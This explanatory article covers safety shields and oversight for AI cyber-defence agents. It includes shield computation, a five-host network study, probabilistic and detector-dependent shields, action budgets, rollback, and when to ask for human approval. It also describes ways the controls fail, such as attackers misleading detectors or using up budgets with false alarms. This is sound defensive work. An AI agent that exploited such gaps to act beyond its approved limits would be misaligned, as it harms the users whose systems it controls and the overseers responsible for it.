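3. Work backwards. Mark any state in which the attacker moves next and at least one of his moves leads to a marked state. Also mark any state in which the defender moves next and all of its moves lead to marked states.
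4. Repeat the third step until there is nothing more to mark. From every state that remains, the defender can keep the rule forever, whatever the attacker does.
5. In each remaining state, block the actions that lead to a marked one.

Suppose an attacker controls the file server and the password server, and can take one of them offline each turn. The rule allows one server to be offline, but not both. If the policy chooses to isolate the file server, the shield blocks the action, because isolation would take that server offline and the attacker could then take down the password server. The shield allows waiting, because if the attacker takes one server down, the defender can repair it before the attacker's next turn.

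The outcome also depends heavily on the rule. In this example, a rule that protects availability prevented the defender from containing a compromised server.

### Five networks that passed the same test

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, used this method to compare network designs. Their reference network has five hosts: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. A forgotten VPN setting lets an attacker go straight from the gateway to the workstation. The rule is that the database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and at least three hosts must stay active.

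Each host can be clean, secretly compromised, known to be compromised, isolated or destroyed. There are 150,000 states, counting whose turn it is and what the software needs to track the rules, and 100,000 of them already break the rule. Working backwards from those eliminated another 26,270 in four rounds, leaving 23,730 states from which the defender can always keep the rule.

The researchers then changed the network or the rules in four ways. In each version, they let a learning attacker play against a learning defender and measured the average share of hosts that stayed clean. The defender could take only actions the shield allowed.

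| Version | States from which the rule can be kept | Actions allowed, on average | Hosts clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| Many more connections | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Attacker may destroy hosts without limit (otherwise at most two) | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must stay active | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Forgotten VPN route removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

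All five versions were certified defensible, meaning the defender can start from the initial state and keep the rule. The version with many more connections and the one without the VPN route have nearly identical structural profiles. Their counts of safe states differ by 548, and the shield allows about the same share of actions in both. Yet the defender kept 22.7% of hosts clean in one and 80.7% in the other.

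Hsain and Almuhammadi attribute the difference mainly to how fast a compromise can spread. Extra connections give the attacker quicker routes but don't change the responses available to the defender. The rule held throughout, even when more than three quarters of the hosts were not clean, because it covers only two specific machines and the number of active hosts. A firm told that its defender is "certified safe" therefore needs to know what the rule covers.

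Relaxing the availability rule from three active hosts to two raised the clean share from 53.9% to 77.9%. A strict limit on downtime therefore reduces security, at least in this small network.

The percentages also depend on how long the two sides trained. With unlimited destruction, the defender kept more than 75% of hosts clean early in training, before the attacker learned to use its moves well. The method is also hard to scale, because 43 hosts with five possible conditions each have more than 10³⁰ combinations. The firm's three servers have only 125, so a shield for the servers alone is feasible if it is built on cautious assumptions about the laptops.

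### When responses sometimes fail

The networks in that study are deterministic, so isolating a host always works. On real machines a command may fail, so it is usually impossible to guarantee that the rule will never be broken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

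Their software first computes β(s), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

The defender also carries a risk allowance, which it divides among the states that might come next. Suppose 2% is left. An action with a 10% chance of leading to a state where β is 15%, and no risk otherwise, uses 1.5% and is allowed. If β in that state were 30%, the action would use 3%, and the shield would block it.

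The shield's limit holds during training as well as afterwards. This is a large advantage over a Lagrange multiplier, which rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit. However, the shield must be given the probabilities that govern safety. The limit also covers the whole future, and if every month carries some unavoidable risk, the chance of an accident approaches 100% over time. A firm would therefore have to set the limit for a fixed period, such as a month.

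Brorholt and colleagues estimate these probabilities during training rather than assuming they are known. Their software needs only a description of which states can follow which, and it recomputes the shield as data accumulates. Suppose the estimated chance that an action leads to an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. With the cautious shield, the software may never collect the data that would show the action to be safe.

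Collecting that data can take many trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, which the researchers use for such ranges, estimating one probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 185 trials. Isolating the file server 185 times to measure how often the isolation goes wrong is reasonable on a digital twin but not on the firm's own network.

### Shields that rely on a detector

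The shields described so far all assume that the defender can see the true state. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, one of the five conditions is a compromised host that the defender has not detected, but the shield uses this condition to decide which actions to allow. A real defender couldn't look up the right row in the table, because it would not have detected the compromise.

In the three-server example, suppose the detector has missed the compromise of the password server. The shield treats that server as clean and allows the policy to isolate the file server. If the attacker then takes the password server offline, the rule is broken even though the shield worked as designed, because the shield's guarantee depends on the detector's accuracy.

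Shielding under partial observation addresses this problem. One approach keeps a list of every state consistent with the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This restores the guarantee as long as the true state is always on the list. But an unsupervised detector can almost never rule out a quiet intruder, so the list soon includes states in which any server might be compromised. The shield would then block most isolations and leave the policy few responses to choose from.

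A less strict version uses the defender's belief. If the firm accepts a 1% risk of breaking the rule, the shield blocks the isolation of the file server when the defender puts the probability that the password server is compromised at 3%. If an inspection lowers that probability to 0.5%, the shield allows the isolation. This version is more practical, but poor calibration and correlated alerts now distort the shield as well as the policy, and an attacker who can mislead the detector can cause errors in both.

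The most dependable rules therefore concern things the defender can check directly, such as how many hosts it has taken offline. The defender can follow a rule like "never isolate two servers at once" without estimating what the attacker controls. Such a rule cannot stop the attacker from taking a server down, but it limits the damage from the defender's own mistakes. The defender still has to confirm that each command ran, because some commands in the Swedish test did not.

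### Budgets, trial runs and rollback

An action budget is the simplest such rule. If the firm lets the policy keep at most three laptops offline at once, the defender can remove at most 72 of the firm's 960 laptop-hours a day, however bad the detector or the policy becomes. However, an attacker can use up the budget by provoking false alarms on three laptops and then attack a fourth, so an on-call person should be able to raise the limit.

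A trial in which the policy only recommends responses must produce many recommendations to show that harmful ones are rare. If the policy makes 300 recommendations in a month and analysts find none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At the same volume, a 1% rate would mean 36 harmful responses a year. A month may also pass without rare events such as a disk failure or an emergency password reset, so the firm should stage a few of these during the trial.

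Automatic rollback reverses a response unless someone confirms it in time. For example, it might reconnect an isolated laptop after an hour. Signs of trouble, such as logins failing across the office just after the policy has acted, can also trigger rollback. Rollback must not depend on the machine that the policy isolated. If administrators need the password server to log in, isolating it may lock them out and stop them from reconnecting it. An attacker who knows about the one-hour limit can wait for it to expire, so new evidence of compromise should restart the timer.

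Rolling back a response doesn't always undo the harm it caused. Reconnecting a server doesn't recover the orders lost while it was disconnected, and a brake message that arrives a minute late is useless.

### Acting first or asking first

Lohn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an autonomous defender loses its speed advantage if it waits for human approval at every step, but that some actions, such as stopping a service or permanently wiping a user's computer, are risky without approval. They suggested levels of autonomy similar to those for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. They also noted that people can sometimes keep up with an attack, because copying large files takes time and attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. In the American edition of the report, CSET recorded that most of the people consulted saw partial autonomy as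 a necessary interim step.

A short calculation shows which actions can safely come before approval. Let b be the belief that a host is compromised, v the loss per minute from an intruder left alone on it, and k the loss per minute from isolating it. A person takes T minutes to answer and then always decides correctly. Asking first loses bvT on average. Isolating first loses kT. Isolating first is therefore better when

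b > k/v

The waiting time T cancels out. If isolating a laptop loses 1 point a minute and an intruder on it would lose 20, the defender should isolate first whenever it puts the probability of an intruder above 5%. If isolating the password server loses 40 points a minute and an intruder there would lose 100, the threshold is 40%.

Wiping a laptop is different because a mistake can't be reversed. Suppose an unnecessary wipe loses 500 points of work. If a person answers in ten minutes, wiping without waiting is better only if the defender is more than 71% sure the laptop is compromised. If the answer takes an hour at night, the threshold falls to 29%, which would mean wiping many clean laptops. The main argument for taking reversible actions first is that they can remove the need to hurry. If the defender isolates the laptop and this stops the damage, the decision to wipe can wait until morning.

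The NCSC's current position is more cautious. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, set it out in September 2026 in *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an attack works, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success, as Martin reports. A failed defensive action can also bring down the systems it was meant to protect, whereas a failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence if both took down the company's IT. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

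He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For the forty-laptop firm, those factors might lead to rules like these:

| Action | Who is affected | Can it be undone? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect a host | Almost nobody | Nothing to undo | The policy |
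| Isolate a laptop | One person | Yes, in seconds | The policy, for up to three laptops and one hour each |
| Isolate a server | Everyone | The server can be reconnected, but lost work stays lost | A person, or the policy if files are being encrypted and no restore from backup is under way |
| Wipe a host | One person or everyone | No | A person, after copying the disk and memory |

Requiring approval for every action, even isolating one laptop, seems too strict when some intruders hand over access in 22 seconds. Chismon's caution is justified for servers, since nobody has shown that a learned policy can make those decisions reliably. He says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem.

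The NCSC is nevertheless building such defences. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme for AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks (the name is unrelated to shields in the technical sense). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the programme will require AI that is reliable and explainable enough for live systems, and individual organisations will keep control of their agents. Explanations matter because people may review actions only afterwards. In separate guidance on AI agents, the NCSC warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

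In the meantime, Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way". The shielded-analysis study offers some support for this. Removing one forgotten VPN route, without relaxing the availability rule, raised the share of clean hosts from 53.9% to 80.7%, more than any other change tested.
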